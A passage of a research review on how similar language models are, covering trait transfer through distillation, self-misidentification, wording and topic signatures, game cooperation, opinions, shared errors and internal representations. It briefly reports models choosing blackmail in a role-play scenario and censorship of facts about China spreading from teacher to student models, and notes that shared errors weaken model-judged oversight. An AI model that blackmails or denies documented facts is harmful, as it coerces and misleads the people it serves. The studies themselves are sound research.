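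The researchers don't think this is subliminal learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights, and the students' scores differed from their teachers', with less date confusion but more blackmail. The argument from starting weights is weaker now that Tang and colleagues have found some transfer between models without a common start. However, that study used meaningless number lists, whereas a student can learn a tendency to role-play from the content of Gemini's answers.

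Google DeepMind leaves two explanations open. Some remaining answers may contain mild forms of the trait that filters miss. Alternatively, the student may infer from the answers what kind of assistant would write them, and take on that assistant's other traits. The steady rise in date confusion is mild evidence for such inference, but the three traits responded differently, so a single quality of "being like Gemini" can't explain all three.

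### The same test with open models

All of Google DeepMind's main comparisons used a Gemini base model. A replication with open models used students and teachers from different developers, again with prompts like those in Olmo's fine-tuning data. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which was already an assistant before the experiment, chose blackmail in about 5% of trials. Fine-tuning it on answers by Gemma 4, which chose blackmail nearly every time, raised its rate to 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, while replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with a Qwen model's lowered it to 9%. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model did not acquire the behaviour from the same teacher, so transfer also depends on the student.

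Negative emotion passed from teacher to student in this study, unlike in the Gemini study. The teacher was the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which is unusually prone to expressing despair when users keep rejecting its answers. A Qwen3.5 base model trained on its replies scored higher for negative emotion than one trained on a Llama model's replies, even after a filter had removed every reply with visible negative emotion. The two studies may differ because this teacher had more of the trait to pass on, but neither tested that.

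A model can pick up censorship from another model's answers on unrelated topics. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 assistant denied well-documented facts about politically sensitive events in China about 44% of the time, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model did so about 1% of the time. Training the Llama model on Qwen's answers raised its rate to around 35%, although only 4 of the 20,000 prompts and answers touched on China and a filter had removed those. Adding 660 prompts about China with answers by Gemma lowered the rate to about 5%. Meta and Alibaba pretrained the two models separately, so their similarity after fine-tuning came from Qwen's answers.

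### Models that give another model's name

Distillation between companies is harder to document because developers rarely announce it. One possible clue is the name a model gives for itself. In an August 2026 survey, 190 models were asked questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages, with no system prompt. About 60% of the models gave another model's name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers.

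When Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and K2.5 misidentified themselves, they claimed to be Claude, Anthropic's model, at least 95% of the time. Their fine-tuning data may have included Claude's replies, and the error could have persisted across versions because Moonshot reused that data. But the web also contains many conversations with Claude, which may be in any model's pretraining data. Claude itself sometimes claims to be Qwen or DeepSeek in Chinese, and this seems more likely to come from web text than from training on its competitors' answers. A shared wrong name could therefore come from either shared pretraining data or a shared teacher model.

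A model that identifies itself correctly may still have been trained on another model's text, because developers can remove examples of mistaken self-identification, as Google did with the synthetic text it used for *Gemma 2*. In the replication with open models, deleting every Gemma reply that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the Qwen student from calling itself Gemma, but the student still showed just as much negative emotion.

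## How alike are released models of one family?

Training experiments show what can make models alike. To measure how alike released models are, researchers compare their outputs, which requires no access to the training data and works for much larger models. Models of one family tend to word their answers similarly, but their choices and opinions often differ.

### Wording

On the website Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million of these votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. For two smaller sets of votes that include the answers, they also measured how similar the two models' wording was, giving rare words more weight. Before using any votes, they sorted the pairs by how closely the models are related. The table uses "updates" for pairs of dated releases of one model,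 such as the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4, which the paper calls "versions".

| Kind of pair | Wording, in standard deviations above the average pair | Steepness of votes | Correlation of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates of one model | 2.4 to 3.0 | 1.37 | 0.50 |
| Sizes of one version, such as Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.26 | 0.27 |
| Different versions from one developer, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 1.12 | 0.33 |
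| Unrelated models | Below 0 | 1 | 0.14 |

If wording similarity followed a bell curve, a typical pair of sizes would be more alike than about 95% of all pairs, and a typical pair of versions would be more alike than about 80%. The data hypothesis predicts this order, but shared post-training and distillation could also explain it.

Within a family, updates of the same model are the most alike. They usually have the same size, and they may also share a pretraining run, because a developer can make an update by repeating only the post-training. Both could help explain why updates are more alike than models of different sizes. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, a shared pretraining run strongly affected refusals.

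Some of the labels are doubtful. For example, the list of size pairs includes ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3, which are successive versions of the same size (6 billion parameters). When Bakshi and colleagues dropped the models that were hardest to classify, their results for votes barely changed.

The votes provide a second measure of similarity. Arena gives each model a score, s, and the gap between two scores is supposed to determine the odds that one model beats the other. Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier, k, for each kind of pair:

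log(P / (1 − P)) = k × (s1 − s2)

Here P is the probability that the first model wins. By definition, k is 1 for unrelated models. It was higher for relatives, so voters favoured the better of two relatives more consistently than the scores implied. For instance, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against the same other models implied only 60.3%.

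One explanation is that two related answers share many of their quirks, which leaves voters to decide on the few points where the answers differ. In a standard model of choice,

k = √((1 − ρ0) / (1 − ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the random ups and downs in the two models' appeal, and ρ0 is the same correlation for unrelated models. If ρ0 is zero, the multiplier of 1.26 for sizes corresponds to a correlation of 0.37, and the multiplier of 1.12 for different versions to 0.20. Bakshi and colleagues can't rule out other explanations, such as differences between voters.

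The evidence that different sizes are more alike than different versions is weaker in the votes than in the wording. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the multipliers were 1.15 for different sizes and 1.17 for different versions. The ratings in the table come from another dataset, in which 1,396 people scored several answers side by side. There too, the figure was slightly higher for different versions than for different sizes. Two sizes may word their answers alike but succeed on different prompts, which would be expected if the small model fails at some things the large one can do.

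Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured wording differently, by training classifiers to identify which model had written a text. The last column rescales accuracy as for Suzuki and colleagues' classifier, so that guessing scores 0%.

| Models to tell apart | Accuracy | Guessing | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five assistants from different developers | 97.1% | 20% | 96% |
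| Assistants of similar size from four families | 96.3% | 25% | 95% |
| Base models of similar size from four families | 87.3% | 25% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 assistants of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters | 59.8% | 25% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B as a base model and as an assistant | 96.8% | 50% | 94% |

Qwen2.5 models of different sizes were much harder to tell apart than models from different families, although the sizes cover a tenfold range. This matches what Suzuki and colleagues found in base models they had trained on the same data. But the sizes were far from identical. When the classifier chose between two of them, its accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%, depending on the pair.

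The base and assistant forms of one Qwen2.5 model were easier to distinguish than any two sizes of assistant. This is partly because a base model continues a text, while an assistant answers it. Still, if post-training changes a model's writing this much, it could also be why assistants of different sizes write alike.

Much of the signature lies in the choice of words. After Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the remaining words, a classifier still identified the four assistants 88.9% of the time. A classifier given only the first token of an answer was right about 50% of the time. For the base models, shuffling reduced accuracy to 68.3%. The assistants and base models responded to different prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that post-training gives each family characteristic words and openings. Post-training can't be the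 only source of differences in wording, though, because the families' base models were already distinguishable.

### Topics and answers

An ordinary prompt largely determines what a model writes about. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, therefore gave sixteen open-weight models only short, neutral openings such as "Actually,". They also left out the markers that normally indicate the start of the user's turn. Each model wrote 16,000 texts, and the larger gpt-oss model labelled their topics. Labels from two other models gave similar results.

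The families differed clearly in what they wrote. OpenAI's gpt-oss models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time. Llama models' most frequent subject was literature, at 9.1%, and Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions. Religion accounted for 4.6% of the DeepSeek models' texts but less than 0.05% of gpt-oss's.

Kwon and Zou scored the similarity of two models' topics by subtracting the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their topic distributions, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, from 1. Identical distributions score 1. The gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters scored 0.94. The gpt-oss family's topics on one half of the prompts scored about 0.92 against its topics on the other half. The sixfold difference in size therefore changed the topics no more than using different neutral prompts did.

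A simple classifier identified the family behind a single text 80.4% of the time and the exact model 49.6% of the time. Seven of the sixteen models are Qwen, so always answering "Qwen" would give the right family about 44% of the time. When the classifier picked the wrong model, it still picked one from the right family about three-fifths of the time, and it most often confused models that differ only in size.

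DeepSeek was the exception. Its V3 and V3.1 models have the same number of parameters, but their topics were not especially similar. Unlike V3, V3.1 can reason at length before it answers, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since the reasoning and non-reasoning forms of the largest general Qwen3 model scored 0.93. Something else that DeepSeek changed between versions probably mattered more.

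These tendencies could come from pretraining data or from post-training. All sixteen models had been through post-training, and leaving out the usual markers doesn't undo it. Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen's exam questions reflect heavy use of such questions in its training. The tendency of gpt-oss to produce programming content could come from reinforcement learning on programming problems as easily as from its pretraining corpus.

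Models from different versions are more loosely related. Qiao and colleagues gave 32 models the same 10,000 benchmark questions, represented the meaning of each response as a list of numbers, and averaged the distances between each two models' responses to the same questions. Outside the Claude family, few of their pairs are different sizes of the same version. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest other model belonged to the same family, compared with about five expected by chance. With other ways of comparing the responses, the count fell to 17 or 14.

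Family membership explains only part of this map. The closest pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI released more than two years apart. Many of the questions have short answers, so the two may be close only because they format those answers alike. Qwen2.5 72B was far from the other models, including later Qwen models, and this held across four ways of representing the responses. Several recent GPT, Gemini and Qwen models had their nearest neighbour in another family. Qiao and colleagues note that the distances can't show whether changes in data, training or the way models generate text changed a family's position on the map.

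### Cooperation in games

A model's wording and topics are weak evidence of how it acts when its choices have consequences. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games from economics. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 point each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. The players know that the game lasts ten rounds and see all earlier moves.

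The table lists cooperation rates for some of the models. Affonso tested both the smaller and larger models against fixed strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move, but tested only the smaller ones against one another.

| Model | Cooperation | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without extended reasoning | 39% to 40% | Models and fixed strategies |
| Claude Sonnet and Opus, 4.5 and 4.6 | 69% to 72% | Fixed strategies |
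| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Models and fixed strategies |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Models and fixed strategies |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% | Models and fixed strategies |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Models and fixed strategies |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Models and fixed strategies |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | Fixed strategies |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | Models and fixed strategies |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | Models and fixed strategies |
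| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | Models and fixed strategies |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | Fixed strategies |

These rates are hard to reconcile with a lasting family signature. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%, which covers most of the range in the whole study. Google's rate rose sevenfold from one Flash model to a later one, while OpenAI's small models cooperated less and less. Affonso describes a fall from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's generations, but this compares a Mini model with a Nano model, so it mixes a change of version with a change of size. Among the Mini models alone, the rate still fell from 50.3% to 6.3%.

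Models of different sizes within one version didn't reliably match either. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated more than twice as often as GPT-4.1 Nano against the same kinds of opponent. The 30-point gap between Haiku and the larger Claude models may be another effect of size, and Affonso suggests that cooperation may grow with capability, but these models also faced different opponents. Opponents strongly affect cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected. If Haiku met more defectors, that would explain part of the gap.

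A model's response to its opponent's last move is a better basis for comparison because it depends less on the opponent. Five of the six Claude entries in the study, including at least one form of Haiku, usually cooperated after the opponent cooperated and rarely did so after it defected. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro also behaved alike, cooperating after 83.6% and 77.5% of cooperative moves but after only 0.3% and 2.8% of defections. Gemini 2.0 Flash seldom cooperated whatever its opponent did, so the pattern applies to the newer Gemini version, not the whole family.

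Affonso also compared the word frequencies in the explanations that the models wrote while choosing. He scored each model with the silhouette, the measure of clustering that Itzhak and colleagues used for cognitive biases. Claude models scored between 0.20 and 0.62, with an average of 0.48, so they formed a clear group. The group included Haiku, despite its lower cooperation rate. Claude models mentioned fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other developers' models did. The OpenAI models with reported scores ranged from −0.68 to −0.54, which means that each was closer to another developer's models than to other OpenAI models. The average across all developers was only 0.001.

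Anthropic's models therefore reason in a similar style but cooperate at different rates, while OpenAI's differ in both. Affonso thinks Anthropic's post-training may impose more consistent habits, but he says such a comparison can't identify the cause. The choice of models may also explain some of the contrast. All the Claude models came from two neighbouring generations, 4.5 and 4.6, while the OpenAI models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. A study of OpenAI models released within a few months of each other might find them more alike.

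### Strengths and internal representations

A family can also have a characteristic pattern of strengths. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, applies principal component analysis to benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that explain as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component explained about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it represents general ability.

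The second component gave positive weights to tasks that a model carries out over many steps, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were OpenAI models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5. A developer's models can therefore share strengths across several versions and, in OpenAI's case, across very different sizes.

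This component was only borderline significant when compared with random data, and Epoch AI had to estimate missing scores from similar models, which could make related models look more alike than they are. Four of the top five models were versions of Claude Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence about Claude's other sizes. Epoch AI attributes the result to Anthropic's deliberate focus on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little supervision. Such specialisation would probably involve post-training as well as pretraining data.

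Models of one family can look very similar internally even when little of that similarity is specific to the family. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* had models read short passages about people in various emotional states and recorded the average internal activity for each of 21 categories. It then measured how similar this activity was for each pair of categories and correlated the resulting 210 values between models. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest correlation, 0.92, but the lowest between any two of the study's five main architectures was still 0.74. Most of the similarity is therefore common to language models, and the weights that Llama 3.2 inherited could account for the rest.

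Post-training changed these representations little: the base and assistant forms of each of the five models correlated at 0.92 or more. Models with similar representations could still behave differently. The representations of Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B correlated at 0.81, but the two models scored at opposite ends of the compliance scales in a separate test. Qwen abandoned its claims more readily when someone disputed them, and Llama followed procedural instructions more consistently.

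### Opinions and clinical judgements

Opinions provide some of the clearest evidence against a signature shared by models of one family. *Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models questions on 20 subjects, including abortion, immigration and lifestyle. On two-sided subjects, each answer was scored from −1 to 1 according to the side it favoured. The distance between two models was half the average difference between their scores, so models that always took opposite extremes would be 1 apart.

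The study included two models from each of four families. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were notably close, but the pairs from Llama, DeepSeek and IBM's Granite were not. The closeness of the GPT models may be weak evidence of shared views, because they refused more often than the others when asked to answer without any reasoning. The distance measure counted a refusal as 0, the same as a neutral answer, so two models that both refused a question appeared to agree perfectly. Qwen2.5 was also close to the GPT models, although it belongs to another family.

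The Llama models differed mainly in how strongly they answered. On all 14 two-sided subjects, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 leaned the same way on average, and the larger model leaned further on 12. On immigration, for example, the small model averaged 0.24 towards the favourable side and the large one 0.63. But most models from other developers also leaned the same way on most subjects, so leaning the same way is weak evidence of a family trait.

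All four pairs compare different versions. The Llama models also differ in size, and the others are successive releases. Kour and colleagues conclude that a company can't assume a newer version will express the same opinions as the old one. Their results contradict the claim that a family has a stable signature across versions, but they don't test the narrower claim that different sizes of one version express similar opinions.

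Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, came closer to testing it. They asked each of sixteen models to interpret 15 invented psychotherapy cases as an experienced supervisor would, 30 times per case. The models included four pairs of a smaller and a larger model: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Ministral 14B and Mistral Large, Gemma 4 at 26 and 31 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro.

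The researchers measured each text's dissent, which is 1 minus its average similarity to the other models' texts on the same case. High dissent means that the model strayed from the rest of the panel. The smaller and larger models in each pair differed clearly in dissent, but the larger model strayed further in some pairs and the smaller one in others. A developer therefore can't infer from another family how its own small model will differ from its large one.

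This is only indirect evidence of how alike the siblings are. If one sibling has a dissent of 0.10 and the other 0.12, they can't have written identical texts, but they may still be more like each other than like any other model. Equal dissent wouldn't prove they are alike, since two models can differ from the panel in different ways. Vega-Barbas and colleagues found some grouping by family, but they had only five pairs of related models. The Gemma pair also barely tests the effect of size, because the larger model has only a fifth more parameters.

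The differences were also small in absolute terms. On a scale from 1 (all texts identical) to 16 (nothing in common), the panel averaged 1.69, while repeated answers from a single model reached 1.43. Because nearly all the models wrote similar texts, no family could stand out much. Even so, which model wrote a text accounted for 47% of the variation in dissent, compared with 20% for the case it described. Individual models had stable habits, which their family only partly explained.

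### Why closed models cannot separate data from post-training

Many of the models in these comparisons, including Claude, Gemini and most GPT models, are closed. Outsiders can send them prompts but can't examine their weights or their training data. More comparisons of such models can measure likeness more precisely without revealing its cause. To see why, suppose that the similarity of two models is

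similarity = baseline + a × D + b × P

where D is 1 if the models share pretraining data and 0 if they don't, P does the same for post-training, and a and b are the effects of each. Two sizes of one closed version normally have D = 1 and P = 1, and two unrelated models have D = 0 and P = 0. The difference between the two kinds of pair gives the sum a + b, but neither effect alone. If sizes are 1.6 standard deviations more alike than unrelated models, data could contribute all 1.6, post-training could contribute all of it, or the two could share it in any proportion. Adding a hundred more pairs with the same values of D and P would not help.

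A developer can change both the data and the post-training between versions, and seldom describes either change in full, so comparing versions doesn't solve the problem. Dated updates look more promising, because a developer may keep the pretrained model and change only the post-training. The March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4 may be an example, but OpenAI would have to confirm this.

Models in a closed service can also behave alike for reasons other than training. For example, the company may give every size the same hidden instructions, which could produce a common tone. Kwon and Zou used only open-weight models partly for this reason.

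Researchers can make the missing comparisons with open-weight models when developers also release the base models. They can test a family before post-training, as Sun and colleagues did for wording. They can also run a crossed experiment to get the missing pairs (D = 0 and P = 1, or D = 1 and P = 0), although base models still differ in more than their data.

Only the developer can make these comparisons for closed families. Google DeepMind made one in its experiment with four sets of answers for Gemini 3 Flash. Repeating the experiment with the base models of other Gemini sizes would show whether the same answers produce the same traits at every size.

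## How alike are models from different developers?

Similarity between models in the same family is evidence about their training data only where it exceeds the similarity between unrelated models, most of which also learned from the public web. That baseline similarity is high, although some published figures overstate it.

### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. Any two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so leaving those questions out keeps accuracy from inflating the agreement rate. The answers came from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, and Hugging Face's covered 349 open models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

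When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on Hugging Face. Picking among the wrong options at random would have produced 33% and 13%. The table shows what Kim and colleagues' regressions imply for different kinds of model pair, with the additions in percentage points.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models of average accuracy | 60.2% | 39.8% |
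| Same developer | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Same base architecture | Not available | +7.6 |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.6 | +5.0 |

On Hugging Face, two average models with the same developer and architecture would give the same wrong answer to 54% of the questions they both get wrong, 41 points above chance. Unrelated models are already 27 points above chance, so about two thirds of the excess agreement between related models is not specific to their family. On Helm, that share is over nine tenths. Many models on Hugging Face are other people's adaptations of public base models, so models with the same architecture often share pretraining too. Agreement on Hugging Face also fell by about 2 points for each standard deviation of difference in size.

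Models with different names may still be related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

The comparison with chance assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, but exam writers usually try to include a tempting one. Suppose one wrong option draws 75% of all wrong answers and the other two draw 12.5% each. Two models that err independently would then agree 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time when both were wrong, almost the figure for Helm. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, because accurate models would agree on the true answer and their agreement would count as a shared error.

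Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that uses every question, including those that one or both models get right. Like Cohen's κ, it expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the largest possible amount. The observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. With four options, and with a1 and a2 for the average probability that each model gives the right answer,

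c_exp = a1 × a2 + (1 − a1) × (1 − a2) / 3

The two measures can rank pairs of models in opposite orders. For example, if each model answers 100 four-option questions, always assigns one option a probability of 1, and gets 80 right, the expected agreement between any two models is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both get right | 65 | 80 |
| Questions both get wrong | 5 | 20 |
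| Same wrong answer | 5 | 0 |
| Agreement when both err | 100% | 0% |
| CAPA | 0.13 | 0.42 |

Two models can be similar in which questions they get wrong and in which wrong answers they give. The models in pair A rarely miss the same question, but when they do, they always give the same wrong answer. Those in pair B miss exactly the same questions and never give the same wrong answer. Shared data could produce either pattern, so a study that reports only one of these measures may miss the other kind of similarity.

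Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, which they sorted into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers, so that distillation within a company wouldn't affect the result. On two sets of difficult questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which suggests that post-training contributes to it.

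Both studies found that models make more similar mistakes as they improve, even when they come from different developers, as the convergence explanation predicts. Two large models of the same version may share errors just because both are accurate.

Shared errors also distort studies in which one model grades another, because a judge may accept a wrong answer that it would also have given. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

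### Errors in forecasting

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A model's error is the probability it gave to "yes" minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. These errors correlated at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 across the three pairs of models. The models might have learned some outcomes in training, so Spiro also recalculated the correlations without the 154 questions on which all three were right and extremely confident. The average correlation went from 0.77 to 0.78, so learned outcomes don't explain the similarity.

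The way Spiro computes errors explains a good deal of the correlation, because the same outcome enters both models' errors. Suppose half of the questions resolve as yes and two forecasters independently pick random probabilities between 0 and 1. The outcome contributes a variance of 1/4 to both errors, and each forecaster's guesses add a variance of 1/12. The correlation is then (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75, even though the guesses are unrelated. The three models forecast much better than random guessers, so 0.75 isn't the right baseline for them, but the right one is probably far above zero.

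Spiro cites error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research. The comparison is fair only if those errors came from similar yes-or-no questions. Correlating the models' forecasts separately for questions that resolved as yes and those that resolved as no would remove the problem.

The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared tendency. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

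### Requests with many good answers

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o also used some of the same phrases when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases.

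Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but answers to the same request always share a subject and usually a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer baseline in Jiang and colleagues' data by comparing answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. An average of 0.71 between two developers' models may therefore reflect little more than the fact that both were answering the same request.

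Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some excess similarity remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. However, that test compared answers from the same model, so it's weak evidence about how alike models from different developers are.

Labelling the ideas directly gives stronger evidence. In one set of 2,150 metaphors for time from 43 open models, 90% compared it to a river, as did 81% of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Time was an unusually favourable example for finding similarity, since its metaphors were among the least varied of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study had human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some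 but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for single words, so that answers could be compared by exact match rather than with embeddings. The study put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees, "hammer" 95% of the tools and "carrot" 92% of the vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

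Parikh scored each model by how surprising its answers were compared with the other models' answers. An answer's surprisal is −log₂ of its share of those other answers, with a small correction for answers that no other model gave. An answer with a half share scores 1 bit, and one with an eighth scores 3 bits. Average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Models from the leading American laboratories averaged 1.54 and those from Chinese laboratories 1.59, so the two groups were about equally conventional.

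Across the releases of six major developers, newer models tended to give more common answers, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and surprisal. But the order of releases mixes large and small models, such as Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash. Comparing only models of similar size weakened the correlation to −0.12, which could easily be chance. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over time, while several of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models became less so. The census therefore doesn't show that all developers' models are converging.

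Despite this overall similarity, for 56 of 93 models the closest match in uncommon answers was a model from the same family. Parikh estimated that the number would have been about 43 if models shared only a general tendency towards common or rare answers. Models in the same family therefore share some particular words, but the excess over that estimate is modest.

### Similar representations inside models

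Huh and colleagues' 2024 Platonic representation hypothesis offers a reason to expect models from different developers to become more alike. It holds that as models become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if their architectures and training data differ. Huh and colleagues found that more capable text and image models had more similar representations. One of their arguments was that larger models must perform more tasks, so the sets of tasks that different models perform become more alike.

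*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions these measurements and identifies two ways in which larger models can seem more alike than they are. Some similarity scores rise with the width of the networks, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare many pairs of layers and report the best match, which tends to raise the scores of deeper networks because they have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, the study shuffled the pairing between two models' representations and measured what score to expect by chance.

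After this correction, most of the evidence for overall convergence disappeared, but different models still placed the same inputs close together. Two models might both place "cat" nearest to "dog", but at different distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures of neighbourhoods and of overall similarity differ in more than scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

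*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that researchers cannot assess the hypothesis without specifying which differences between representations to ignore. If they ignore any difference that an invertible linear transformation can remove, convergence can become trivial. Such a transformation can nearly always map three points in three dimensions onto another three, so a test with three inputs would find a perfect match between almost any two models. But models of different widths can hardly meet a requirement that all distances agree.

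In 2025, Li, Vu and colleagues objected in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that the argument about tasks lacked experimental support, and they tested it alongside the effect of shared data. They trained pairs of small models on datasets that shared anywhere from none to all of their examples. The models were image classifiers, an image generator and language models trained on Shakespeare or simple stories. In nearly every case, the more training examples two models shared, the more similar their representations were.

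One experiment varied the task but not the data by using images that each contained a coloured shape and a digit. Two models saw identical images, but one might learn to name the shape while the other learned to name the digit. Their representations became more alike as their labels covered more of the same features. The relationship was strongest in experiments that increased shared data and shared tasks together, but these used other datasets, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable.

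These experiments support the idea that shared training data makes models more alike. But even the models with no examples in common trained on samples from the same source, such as different passages of Shakespeare, so the experiment on shared examples measures the effect of training on the same documents, not the same kind of text. The models were also small, and those in each pair had the same architecture. Models with similar representations might still have behaved differently.

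### Why developers' models are alike

Tempting wrong answers explain some of the likeness between models, but not all of it. To account for them, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, took each pair among 38 models and used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to a question coincide. They counted only the pair's agreement beyond that estimate, then tried to predict this excess from how the two models had answered unrelated, open-ended requests.

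Their prediction rests on file compression. If two texts share many patterns, a program can compress them together into less space than it would otherwise need. With C for compressed length, the distance between answers x and y is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 800 bytes together, the distance between them is 0.8. If they compressed to 600 bytes together, it would be 0.4. Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with the bytes of each answer in random order, then removed the part of the distance they could predict from the shuffled texts. The rest depends on how the answers are put together, not on their length or mix of characters.

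Models that wrote more differently by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. With the models' accuracy and the similarity of their answers' meaning held fixed, the average partial correlation was −0.22, which explains about 5% of the remaining variation in rank. The correlation weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 with better measures of meaning. Panels of five models chosen to write differently still gave fewer wrong answers by majority vote, with 11.4 per 100 questions compared with 12.7 for panels of equally accurate models.

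Some pairs therefore make the same mistakes for reasons beyond tempting answer options. But a baseline drawn from other models also removes any mistake that all of them learned from the same web pages. It can help explain why certain pairs are especially alike, but not why models are so alike overall.

Models give the obvious answer far more consistently than people do. In 20 of Parikh's categories, earlier researchers had recorded the first example that came to people's minds. The most common answer made up 36% of people's responses on average and 69% of the models'. For trees, oak accounted for 31% of people's answers and 95% of the models'. The people were American undergraduates in about 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied more.

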